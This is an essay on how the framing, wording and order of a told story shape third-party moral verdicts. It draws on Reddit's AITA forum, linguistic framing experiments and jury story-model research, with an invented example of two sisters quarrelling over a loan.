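# How the telling of a story changes moral verdicts by crowds and by AI models

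## How a told event becomes a crowd's moral verdict

People often pass moral judgement on events they did not see. A friend describes a quarrel with her landlord, or a stranger on the internet asks whether he treated his brother badly, and the listener decides who was in the wrong. This is a third-party judgement, meaning one made by someone who was not involved in the event. It depends on a story, usually told by someone with a stake in the answer.

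Much of the research on such judgements draws on r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe conflicts from their own lives and strangers vote on who was at fault. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues know of no larger online collection of everyday moral dilemmas (*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, 2025). Computer scientists now use the forum's posts and votes to train and test AI language models.

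### From the event to the label

An AITA verdict starts with an event between two people. One of them selects some of the facts and writes an account of them. Readers have only that account from which to picture the event. They then vote, and after a fixed time the forum publishes one verdict.

The narrator is the person who tells the story, and on AITA the narrator is also a party to the conflict. Framing means any choice about how to tell an event: the words, the order, who narrates and which facts to include. Framing is separate from what happened, so two framings of one event can both be accurate. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses the same distinction when it holds a conflict fixed and changes how the narrator presents it.

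Take an invented conflict between two sisters, told as neutrally as possible:

> Clara lent her sister Nina $2,000 in March, and Nina promised to pay it back by June. By Clara's wedding in September, Nina had paid back nothing. At the wedding dinner, Clara asked Nina about the money in front of the other guests at their table. They argued for several minutes, and Nina went home before the speeches. Clara stayed until the dinner ended. The sisters have not spoken since.

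Each sister could be blamed for something. Nina broke a promise about money, and Clara brought up a private debt in front of guests. Even this version is framed, because it opens with the loan in March instead of the question at the table and leaves out both women's reasons.

Suppose Nina posts on AITA. She decides whether to mention the loan, and whether to put it in the first line or the last. Because Clara writes nothing, readers get a one-sided account, a story from one party without the other party's version. The forum's description asks posters to "give us both sides of the story", as Gordon reports in *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query*. But Nina writes both sides, so readers learn Clara's reasons only as Nina understood them and chose to report them.

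Readers have to reconstruct the event from the narrator's account. Harvey (2020), in *What Reddit Can Teach Us About Moral Philosophy*, describes a habit of AITA narrators that she calls the "sudden turn", in which the other person starts to bawl or shriek midway through an encounter without clear provocation. The narrator leaves out that person's view of the matter, so readers can only guess at it. Harvey observed this habit while reading the forum and did not measure how common it is. She also finds that commenters often notice a narrator's choice of words.

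There is some evidence that readers weigh the moral concerns in a story differently from its narrator. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) searched AITA posts and the highest-scoring comment under each for words tied to five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Narrators with a problem about family and religion very often appealed to both sanctity and loyalty, while the top comments played down loyalty and concentrated on sanctity. The word list was a crude measure, since it found no moral word in 43% of the top comments. It is still plausible that readers reweigh a story's moral concerns, though they can only use the facts the narrator has supplied.

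### What a post must contain

The forum began with a disagreement over an office thermostat. The men had to wear suits and wanted the air colder, but the women didn't. One of the men, a photographer, couldn't find a Reddit forum that would take his question, so he opened his own on June 8, 2013, according to Gordon. Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole* reports 35,000 members in January 2018 and 2.1 million in June 2020, and the science magazine Nautilus later reported 24 million. Membership is a poor measure of activity because people join and then stop visiting. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites the moderators' figure of 2.8 million visitors a week.

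A post's title must be a question that starts with "AITA" or, for something the narrator has not yet done, "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"). A short description of the conflict follows, and this is usually all a voter knows about the people involved. Gordon mentions a limit of 3,000 characters, roughly 500 words, and the average post in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) has 381 words.

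The volunteer moderators also reject posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy or conflicts with large social groups, so the forum's verdicts concern mild, domestic moral questions. Narrators have to accept the forum's verdict, and Diggit Magazine reports that anyone who deletes an active discussion is banned. Moderators remove stories they believe to be false, but only when the case is beyond reasonable doubt, and they told Gordon that there are "probably more than we'd all hope for". When a post is fake, readers picture an event that never took place and vote on it as usual.

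### How votes become one label

Commenters vote by putting an acronym in their comment. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the narrator, NTA ("not the asshole") blames the other party, ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames everyone, and NAH ("no assholes here") blames no one. INFO means the commenter wants more facts before judging. In practice, NTA is less specific. Diggit Magazine takes it to mean that the other party is the asshole, while *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) treats it as a judgement on the narrator alone. Someone who writes NTA under Nina's post may be condemning Clara, or may only be clearing Nina of blame.

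Goglia and colleagues also give a detailed recent account of the voting. For the first 18 hours, readers comment and upvote comments whose acronym they think is right. Downvotes are meant for spam, harassment and off-topic remarks, not for disagreement. At 18 hours a bot attaches a label, which Reddit calls "flair", to the post, and later comments don't change it. About half of the 6.4 million comments the researchers collected didn't count because they carried no verdict, and the bot also ignores comments with a misspelt acronym or more than one acronym.

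Published accounts disagree about how the bot chooses the label. According to *The blame game* (2023), a study of how AITA users assign blame, the label comes from the most upvoted comment. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* likewise assumes one winning comment per thread. Goglia and colleagues say instead that the bot adds up the upvotes of all comments that share an acronym. The forum's system of ranks fits the top-comment version better, since it gives a point to whoever wrote the top comment (*amitheasshole flairs*, a web page of statistics from the forum's bot).

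The label can depend on how the votes are counted. Suppose Nina's post draws one NTA comment with 900 upvotes and three YTA comments with 400 each. The label is NTA if it comes from the top comment, but YTA if the bot adds up the upvotes for each verdict, because YTA then leads by 1,200 to 900.

Researchers have the same choice to make, so the single label that the literature treats as a post's "crowd verdict" may come from the top comment or from a count of comments. The method of counting seems to make little difference for most purposes. Yudkin and colleagues computed each post's share of negative verdicts twice, once weighting comments by their upvotes and once not, and the two measures correlated at 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. In close cases, the label could still depend on the method.

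The top comment arrives after 14.5 minutes on average, according to the bot's statistics, so a voter who turns up in the third hour can read other people's verdicts along with Nina's story. Chen and colleagues tested how knowing other people's verdicts affects a person's own. Their 2,159 participants each read two AITA dilemmas, gave a verdict and a confidence rating on each, and later answered again. In between, some of them saw how AITA users' votes had split. Participants in that group changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, against 5.3% among those who saw no votes. Where their confidence had room to rise, it rose in 25.9% of cases, against 8.6% among those who saw no votes.

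These participants had made up their minds before they saw any numbers, and they saw no arguments. Forum readers can read the arguments before deciding, so other people's views may well influence them more. That influence does not always move them towards the majority, though. Goglia and colleagues found that people who joined a thread after the label appeared mostly agreed with the majority on whether to blame or clear the person, but diverged from its exact verdict. In any case, adding more voters cannot remove a slant that they all take from the same account.

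### What people ask about, and how strangers answer

The crowd sides with most narrators. The bot's statistics cover about 42,000 labels from November 2022 to early April 2023. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* instead counted the verdicts in 1,260,818 individual comments under 7,500 posts from January 2017 to August 2019.

| Verdict | Share of post labels in *amitheasshole flairs* | Share of comments in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* |
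|---|---|---|
| NTA | 72% | 57% |
| YTA | 16% | 30% |
| NAH | 5% | 7% |
| ESH | 4% | 6% |
| INFO | 2% | not counted |

The columns come from different years, and the second includes only posts with at least 50 comments, which may explain some of the gap. The labelling probably explains some of it too. If a third of commenters blame Nina and the rest clear her, her post will normally be labelled NTA, and the label won't show that anyone disagreed.

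Narrators may do so well for several reasons. Harvey describes a steady supply of stories in which the narrator was plainly in the right, enough that irritated users set up a parody forum called "Am I the Angel". Posts that earn an NTA also typically score higher than posts that draw condemnation, so a casual visitor sees a larger share of blameless narrators than the forum contains. And some narrators who were in the wrong may have won favorable verdicts by telling the story well. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each of these contributes.

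Yudkin and colleagues are the best source on what the posts are about. They started with 509,230 posts, dropped those with fewer than five comments, and after further cleaning had 369,161 posts and 11.3 million comments that gave a verdict, all from April 2018 to July 2021. They read several hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma. They then recruited 1,227 people to apply the list to about 5,000 posts, and trained a language model on the results to classify the rest.

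Family is the most common setting, at 21% of posts, ahead of the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%). The most common dilemma, present in 44.2% of posts, is what the researchers call a relational transgression, which means doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. In 89% of posts, the narrator is the person being judged. Across those posts, an average of 31% of verdicts, weighted by upvotes, were YTA or ESH. Cheating drew the most condemnation (45.3%), followed by misrepresentation (43.2%) and, to the researchers' surprise, passing judgement on other people (42.7%). Intentional harm drew less (39.2%), although the worst cases of harm probably never reach a forum meant for uncertain ones.

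Reddit's users are young, with 44% of them between 18 and 29, so Yudkin and colleagues checked their results against a sample of 510 people chosen to resemble the US population. These participants described an occasion when they had worried about being in the wrong. The types of dilemma that were common on AITA were also common in this sample (a correlation of 0.73), and the types that AITA users condemned also drew harsher ratings there (0.68). In a separate exercise, online workers judged AITA posts, and their verdicts correlated with the forum's at 0.59. This is reasonable evidence that AITA voters' moral judgments are not unusual, but it doesn't show that the posts described events fairly, because the workers read the same narrators' accounts.

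In the study, the least condemned type of conduct was the relational omission, a failure to do what the other person wants or expects, with 23.6% negative verdicts against 32.7% for relational transgressions. Nina can choose to describe her early exit as walking out of a wedding dinner, which sounds like a transgression, or as not staying for the speeches, which sounds like an omission. The percentages compare different posts about different conduct, so they can't be used to predict how a change of wording would affect her own verdict.

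## Words that assign agency and victimhood

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers write two versions of the same story and randomly assign readers to one. If readers of one version blame someone more, the wording must be the reason. Psychologists have tested both the grammar that connects a person to an outcome and labels such as "victim" that tell readers who was wronged.

### How a sentence connects a person to an outcome

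Linguists call whoever brings about an event the agent, and whoever or whatever the event affects the patient. In "she toppled the candle", she is the agent and the candle is the patient. The verb is transitive, which means it takes an object. According to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), making something the subject of a transitive clause suggests that it is aware, acts willingly and causes the result. "The candle toppled" uses the same verb intransitively. The candle is now the subject, and the sentence has no place for the person who knocked it over, although readers may still guess that someone did.

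A passive sentence can name the person who acted, as in "the candle was toppled by Mrs. Smith." Without her name, "the candle was toppled" still implies that somebody did it, while the intransitive "the candle toppled" could also describe a candle blown over by the wind. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, compare only transitive and intransitive wordings, and distinguish that contrast from the one between active and passive voice.

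In the first study, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs. Smith who accidentally starts a fire at a restaurant. Her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet. In the agentive version, she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the non-agentive version, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The two versions have the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, but differ in how they use six verbs. On average, students who read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also thought she should pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, an average of $935 compared with $689.

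Readers of the agentive version may have charged Mrs. Smith more only because they blamed her more. Fausey and Boroditsky therefore told another 179 students that an independent panel had already scored her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The average charge rose from $426 at the lowest score to $974 at the highest. The grammar still had a separate effect, with readers of the agentive version charging an average of $731 and readers of the non-agentive version $578.

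The two versions may not describe the same accident. "She flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle" suggests a careless movement of the hand, while a napkin that flopped could have slid off her lap. The third study partly addresses this problem by letting many participants see the event for themselves. All 589 online participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which Janet Jackson's costume came apart during a dance move with Justin Timberlake and exposed her breast. About two-thirds also watched six seconds of video, before or after reading. Participants who read that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame. Those who read that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore" gave him 30% and attributed more to chance. The researchers found no sign that the video weakened the effect.

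Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, for 1674 to 1913. Cases with the phrase "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, compared with 57% for "it burned". They note that people may have used agentive phrases like "burned it" more often when the defendant was guilty. A later experiment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* (Buyruk and Boroditsky, 2023) makes this more plausible. Participants were shown an event and asked to describe it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use transitive verbs, and those who used transitive verbs wanted the person to pay more.

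### How well the grammar effect holds up

The restaurant fire result has replicated well in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two studies with a large group of Americans and confirmed both results. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019), a conference poster, also found the effect among undergraduates, and no significant evidence that it depended on the protagonist's race.

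The effect is much weaker in Croatian. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis on how agentive language affects blame for accidents, reports the replication's effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For blame, d was 0.58 in English and 0.18 in Croatian. For money, it was 0.47 in English, while the Croatian students showed no effect. Posavec then wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian and had 462 people each read some in agentive form and others in non-agentive form. The grammar changed blame in only four stories and punishment in none.

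The Croatian results could reflect the language, local views about who pays for damage in a restaurant, or the particular stories. The English studies of accidents used only the restaurant fire and the Super Bowl, so they can't show which explanation is right. It would be wrong to treat a half-standard-deviation effect as typical of everyday conflicts.

Petersen and Almor varied the description of an AI system in a similar way. In their study, 122 students read that an AI model called Dr. A.I. had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, the model was an agent that "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, it was an instrument that a company had created, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale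 from 1 to 100.

The average responsibility ratings hardly differed. The AI scored 49.9 as an agent and 49.1 as an instrument, and the company scored 72.1 and 69.3. Differences appeared only when the researchers accounted for the students' experience with AI. Only students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story presented it as an agent. In the same kind of analysis, agentive wording appeared to reduce the company's responsibility, especially among experienced students, even though the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version. This is weak evidence that a company can shift blame onto its product by describing it as an agent. The sample was small, and the versions differed in more than grammar, since only one mentioned an "error".

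That experiment also mixed passive wording with other changes. Bender and Beller (2017), in *Agents and Patients in Physical Settings*, varied the passive more cleanly. They asked speakers of German and Tongan what caused a glass to break, and participants saw the man as the cause whether he "breaks the glass", the glass "is broken by the man" or the glass "breaks". Because the question was about cause rather than blame, a passive might still soften blame. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found that narrators' use of the passive about themselves differs between AITA posts with different verdicts, but those posts also differ in many other ways.

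### Calling someone the victim

A label can assign roles more openly than grammar can. People accused of misconduct, or their supporters, sometimes present the accused as the real victim, a tactic that psychologists call victim framing. It is one part of a broader strategy called DARVO, for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender". *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research that linked DARVO to victims blaming themselves more and observers believing them less. Learning about DARVO reduced its impact.

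Flusberg and colleagues tested the victim label separately from the denial and the attack. Across five experiments, 2,941 Americans read short, fictionalized news reports that applied victim language to the accuser, the accused or neither. The label appeared in the headline and in a quotation, such as a friend's remark that the accused man "is a victim of false allegations who deserves to be believed". In four experiments, participants rated their empathy for each person and how believable, harmed and responsible each one was. The researchers combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 6. In the police experiment, participants rated emotional suffering instead of believability and harm, because nobody disputed what had happened.

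Participants also copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most and could add anything else that had influenced them. The researchers called those whose answers included victim language "citers". The table shows, in Cohen's d, how much more participants supported the accused when the victim label was applied to the accused instead of the accuser. In the police experiment, the officer takes the place of the accused.

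| Scenario in Flusberg and colleagues | Participants | Share who were citers | Effect on everyone | Effect on citers | Effect on non-citers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man accused of sexually assaulting a woman | 600 | 36.5% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Woman accused of sexually assaulting a man | 602 | 44.3% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Sexual assault allegation between two men or two women | 558 | 34.3% | not significant | 0.54 | 0.03 |
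| Celebrity or plumber accused of assaulting an ex-girlfriend | 577 | 37.4% | 0.54 | 1.28 | 0.11 |
| Police officer who shot an unarmed civilian | 604 | 30.3% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Flusberg and colleagues conclude that only citers showed a reliable effect. The one exception was in the first experiment, where non-citers also supported the accused man somewhat more when he was given the label.

The citers' figures may overstate the label's effect on people who noticed it, because participants sorted themselves into citers and non-citers after reading. A person who already sided with the accused might copy out the friend's defence of him as a good summary of their own view. This can't explain the whole result, since the researchers assigned the reports at random and still found differences across all participants in most experiments.

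The first experiment also tested whether it mattered who applied the label. In the report that presented the accused student, David, as the victim, either David said "I am a victim of false allegations" or a friend said it for him. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, even though David had an obvious motive to call himself a victim. This is relevant to AITA, where narrators can call themselves the victim.

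On average, participants supported the accuser or the wounded civilian more than the other party, whichever party had the label. The police shooting came closest to a reversal. When the civilian had the label, he scored 3.78 and the officer 2.61. When the officer had it, the civilian scored 3.24 and the officer 3.12, and among citers the officer scored higher. Such a label could plausibly change the verdict in a close case, though none of these experiments measured verdicts.

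The label for a whole event seems to affect moral verdicts less. Some of the worst racial violence in American history took place in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921. People called it the Tulsa Race Riot until 2018, when a state commission adopted the word "massacre". Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024), in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, gave 306 people in Oklahoma and the United Kingdom an 827-word factual summary that used "riot", "massacre" or the neutral "event" nine times. They expected "riot" to direct blame at Black Tulsans and "massacre" at White Tulsans.

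Calling the violence a "riot" or a "massacre" had no effect on its own. "Riot" led to harsher ratings of Black Tulsans among people who already knew about the violence, as the researchers had predicted, but among people who didn't, "massacre" had that effect, contrary to their prediction. Ratings of White Tulsans didn't vary significantly with the label in either group. Prior knowledge made a clearer difference. On a seven-point scale, people who knew about the violence rated Black Tulsans about 0.6 points less harshly, and White Tulsans about 0.6 points more harshly, than people who didn't.

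The long summary may have left little for a label to add. Flusberg and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their domestic violence report, which contained few details, produced the largest effects. But when they varied the amount of detail directly, in the experiment with a male accuser, it made no difference. It may also matter that "victim" refers to a person, while "riot" and "massacre" describe an event, so readers still have to work out who was to blame.

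### The wedding dinner in different words

The story of Clara and Nina can show both kinds of wording at once. This version keeps the facts of the neutral account in the same order, and changes only the grammar and one label:

> Clara lent her sister Nina $2,000 in March, with repayment promised by June. By Clara's wedding in September, the debt had not shrunk. At the wedding dinner, Clara asked Nina about the money in front of the other guests at their table. An argument started and lasted several minutes, and Nina, the victim in all this, went home before the speeches. Clara stayed until the dinner ended. The sisters have not spoken since.

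In this version, nobody makes the promise, leaves the debt unpaid or starts the argument. Clara is still the subject of "lent" and "asked", so she is the only person shown doing anything to anyone. She could reverse this in her own telling by writing that Nina "had paid back nothing", that the money "came up" at dinner, and that Clara was the victim.

The experiments don't show how many AITA voters this would sway. Mrs. Smith had an accident, but Nina broke a promise, and readers may be less willing to let the choice of verb excuse that. The victim label is probably the bigger risk for Clara, although some readers would find it absurd and think worse of Nina for it.

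### A different picture or a hint from the writer

If some readers do become more sympathetic to Nina, the wording may have changed how they picture the event, so that they now imagine a lingering debt and a woman cornered at dinner. Or they may picture the same dinner as before, but assume that the writer called Nina the victim for a reason and take this as a sign that she deserves support. Psychologists call the second process pragmatic inference. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, includes both processes among the mechanisms behind framing effects, and a reader could easily do both.

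If wording affects verdicts by changing how readers picture the event, it should change what they think the person did, even if they never think about the writer. The effect should be smaller when readers have other ways of knowing what happened. If wording instead works by leading readers to infer the writer's view, the effect should depend on whether they notice the wording and trust the writer. It could persist even when readers see a video of the event, because the video doesn't show what the writer thinks. It could also backfire on readers who reject the writer's view.

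The evidence on grammar is mixed. Tonković and colleagues asked participants how active a role Mrs. Smith had played in the fire. According to Posavec, Americans who read the agentive version thought her role was more active. In the second Croatian experiment, the grammar changed neither her perceived role nor the amount she should pay. Both results fit the mental-picture explanation, though readers could also infer an active role from the writer's choice of verb. The Super Bowl study is harder to reconcile with the mental-picture explanation, because participants who had watched the video should have relied less on the text. But six seconds of video may not show what Timberlake intended, so the wording could have shaped how they interpreted it. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that participants may respond to pragmatic cues. Readers have some basis for doing so, since Buyruk and Boroditsky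 found that people's verbs reflected whether they thought an act was intentional.

Pragmatic inference has better support for labels. It explains why the effect is concentrated among people who cite the label, and why a label can backfire. In an earlier experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, participants read about Christine Blasey Ford's allegation of sexual assault against Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court. Presenting Kavanaugh as a victim of false allegations lowered support for him among participants who didn't cite the label. These participants, who were more liberal than most of the others, could easily have resented the suggestion that he deserved sympathy, but it's hard to see how the word "victim" could have given them a more damning picture of the event.

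David's label for himself is a problem for this explanation, because readers who think about a writer's reasons should be suspicious of a man defending himself. Flusberg and colleagues reply that people assume others are honest unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. But an accusation of assault seems like a good reason to doubt the accused's account of himself. If the explanation fits both trust and suspicion here, the comparison is weak evidence for it.

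A third possibility is moral typecasting, in which people who see someone as a victim find it harder to see that person as capable of doing harm. The first experiment offers some support. Participants rated David as less manipulative, callous and narcissistic when the label was on him than when it was on his accuser, Emma. They also rated Emma as worse on these traits when the label was on David than when neither of them had it. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that inference could come first and cause this change in how people see the parties.

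A better test would keep the label the same and change the news source. Flusberg and colleagues predict that liberals would respond less to a victim label in a Fox News story than in a New York Times story, and that conservatives would show the opposite pattern. Their five experiments did not vary the source's credibility in this way.

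## The order of events and the causal story

The wording experiments changed how sentences described an event, but a narrator can also leave the sentences almost unchanged and reorder them. The best-known evidence that order affects verdicts comes from research on jurors, who usually hear the facts in a confusing order.

### How jurors turn evidence into a verdict

At a trial, each witness describes only part of what happened, often out of sequence, and some crucial moments may have had no witness. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors cope by building a story from the evidence, and then judge the story instead of the evidence. The Open University calls their "story model" the most popular psychological theory of jury decisions. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) divides the process into three stages.

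A juror starts by arranging the evidence into a chain of causes and effects. She draws on what she knows about similar events and what she expects a story to contain, such as a triggering event, a goal, an action and its consequences. If the evidence lacks one of these parts, she infers it.

Next, she learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. Each verdict has requirements about who acted, what they did, their state of mind and the circumstances.

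Finally, she looks for the verdict that best fits her story. In her story, the defendant may have been pinned against a wall when he struck. Before she can accept that he acted in self-defence, she has to decide whether being pinned counts as being unable to escape. If the story doesn't meet every requirement of a guilty verdict beyond a reasonable doubt, she should acquit.

Jurors can often build more than one story from the same evidence. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe three tests that determine which story a juror accepts and how confident she is in it:

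- **Coverage** is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- **Coherence** combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself or the evidence that the juror believes. A plausible one matches what she knows about how the world works. A complete one has all its parts, including the motives that connect one event to the next.
- **Uniqueness** is whether the story is the only coherent one available. If there are two, she will have less confidence in either.

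How plausible a story seems depends on the juror. When a jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, Black and White Americans reacted very differently. In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) suggests that Black Americans found it easier to believe that a racist detective had planted evidence, because most of them, or their close relatives, had bad experiences with the justice system. This is an interpretation after the fact, and Hastie and Pennington call their own analysis of the trial speculative.

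On AITA, the narrator has already done most of the first stage. Nina chooses the facts, so her story can easily cover all of them, and Clara offers no rival story. Readers can mainly test whether Nina's story is coherent. Hastie describes similar criminal trials, in which the defence attacks the prosecution's story without telling its own. Jurors' confidence then depends on how coherent that one story is and how well it fits a verdict. He also cites an experiment in which a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story. If the same is true on the forum, Nina might do better to include a weak excuse for Clara than to leave out Clara's reasons.

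### The same evidence in two orders

Pennington and Hastie first interviewed people from jury pools about a murder case (*Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, 1986). People who reached different verdicts had built different stories, but they didn't differ systematically in how they understood the verdict categories. This fits the story model, though people could also have picked a verdict and then made up a story to justify it.

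To find out whether stories cause verdicts, the researchers varied how easy it was to build a story from each side's evidence. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, which argued self-defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The prosecution always went first. Each student then chose between murder and not guilty.

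| Share of students who chose "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The evidence was the same in all four conditions, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. Each side did better when its own evidence was in story order, and the advantages roughly cancelled out when both sides used it. Students also rated evidence in story order as stronger, and their rating of one side's evidence depended partly on the order of the other side's.

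The results for confidence are harder to explain. Whatever their verdict, students were most confident when they had heard both sides in story order. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, but they took it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. The result seems to conflict with the uniqueness test, since two clear and competing stories should leave a juror less certain. Perhaps the students felt surer simply because they could follow the case.

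The experiment is good evidence that order can change a verdict. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from one case and, if the groups were equal, only about 32 students per condition.

### Order in short accounts

This research may not apply to AITA because a forum post is much easier to follow than a trial. A post is short, and one person has already arranged the events as a story. Witness order probably weakened each side's case by making the events hard to piece together. A short post that opens with the quarrel and then goes back to its cause may be no harder to understand than one that tells the events in order.

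People also seem to build stories from written cases. Hastie describes a study in which 20 students each read about one lawsuit and thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen of them relied mainly on a chronological narrative. This shows how they reasoned, but not whether a different order would have changed their decisions.

Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, tested the effect of order in stories a few sentences long. In one, Steve puts a box of tin cans on a high shelf while Nathan works below. Depending on the version, Steve expects the shelf to hold or to break, and it then holds or breaks. Some versions give Steve's expectation before the outcome, and others give it afterwards. Thirty-seven young adults read 64 such stories and assigned each person between 0 and 6 "punishment tokens".

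Participants gave more weight to whatever came last. When Steve expected the shelf to break but it held, people like him received an average punishment of 3.31 tokens if the story ended with the bad intention and 3.02 if it ended with the harmless outcome. When the harm was an accident, ending with the innocent intention lowered the punishment from 1.50 to 1.32, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which judges who watched a mock trial about a traffic accident were less likely to condemn the defendant when an independent eyewitness who supported the defence testified last.

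The effect of order in the shelf stories is small. It may be even smaller on a forum like AITA, where readers can take their time and reread the post. Participants had only four seconds to choose a rating, and the text disappeared before they answered.

In three experiments, Eerland, Sherrill and colleagues (2017) found that participants blamed a person more for the outcome when the text mentioned that person's action first. Their paper is titled *The blame game*, like the AITA study, but is a different work. Neither the order in which the researchers asked about blame nor the order in which the events had happened explained the effect. The researchers were mainly interested in whether "Mark was punching John" leads to more blame than "Mark punched John", and found that it didn't.

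These findings may be compatible. Leloup and colleagues varied the order of two facts about one person, while Eerland and colleagues varied which action readers met first. The most recent fact might stand out when people judge one person's conduct, but when they divide blame between people, the action they read first might seem to have started the trouble. This is a guess, and testing it would take an experiment that varied both kinds of order.

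### Who started it

Someone describing a quarrel must often choose whether to begin with the provocation or the reaction. "Ben broke Tom's phone. Tom shouted at him" makes Tom's shouting a response, while "Tom shouted at Ben. Ben broke his phone" makes Tom seem to have started it. Readers tend to assume that events happened in the order they read about them. *Eventuality type predicts temporal order inferences in discourse comprehension* (Marx and Wittenberg, 2024) studied this inference in 930 participants. A narrator who reverses two events without saying which came first can therefore mislead readers about what happened. If she adds "earlier that day", readers know the true sequence, and any remaining effect on their verdicts comes from how the story is told.

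The order in which events actually happened can matter for good reasons. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. If two friends each toss a coin and win a prize when the coins match, their chance of winning is one half before either toss and still one half after the first. The second toss moves it to zero or one, so on this account the second friend gets the credit or the blame. In a causal chain, where one event makes the next more likely, the first event may change the probability most. Spellman found support for the proposal in four experiments, and also found that the order in which people learn about events affects how they assign causes.

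In *Rational order effects in responsibility attributions*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues (2011) studied blame in a team game where players took turns. Participants blamed the last player less if the team's result was already settled, but they still took account of how well that player had done, which Spellman's account doesn't explain. They did not reduce blame this way when they experienced events in a different order from the one in which the events took place. So people can sometimes distinguish the two orders, at least in a simple game.

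### Stated motives

Intention affects blame far more than order does. In the shelf experiment, people who meant to cause harm received an average of 3.80 punishment tokens, compared with 0.89 for those who didn't. That difference is about ten times the effect of order on punishment for attempted harm. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues also found that intention affected whether participants judged an act wrong, while the order of the act's good and bad effects influenced whether they called it a killing.

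These experiments changed what the person intended, so participants had good reason to change their judgement. On AITA, though, Nina can say she left to avoid ruining the dinner, and nobody can check. If she leaves out a motive, readers may supply one. The students in Hastie's study connected events mostly by inferring the company's motives, and those who held it liable most often inferred greed.

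### The wedding dinner in a different order

This version of Clara and Nina's story moves the loan to the end. Apart from small changes that keep the timing and the people clear, the sentences are those of the neutral account:

> At her wedding dinner in September, Clara asked her sister Nina about the money in front of the other guests at their table. They argued for several minutes, and Nina went home before the speeches. Clara stayed until the dinner ended. The sisters have not spoken since. Clara had lent Nina $2,000 in March, and Nina had promised to pay it back by June. By the wedding, Nina had paid back nothing.

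The story now starts with Clara's question, so readers see it before they know why she asked. In the neutral account, her first action is to lend money. That probably doesn't count against her, since people need some wrongdoing before they blame someone. In *The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014), participants mostly blamed neither person in a scenario when neither had broken a rule, even if the outcome was bad.

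If the result from Eerland and colleagues applies here, the new order should count against Clara, because her embarrassing question comes before Nina's broken promise. But the story now ends on the unpaid debt, and Leloup and colleagues' result suggests readers might give this more weight. So Nina couldn't be sure that moving the loan would help her.

The title of an AITA post may matter more than the order of the sentences below it. Hastie reports that a lawyer who previews a story in the opening statement makes a matching verdict more likely. A title could work in a similar way, because readers see it before any of the facts. In her title, Nina could ask whether she was wrong to leave a wedding early, or whether she was wrong not to repay her sister before it. Both questions fit the same post, but they give readers different events to explain.

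### Absorption in a story

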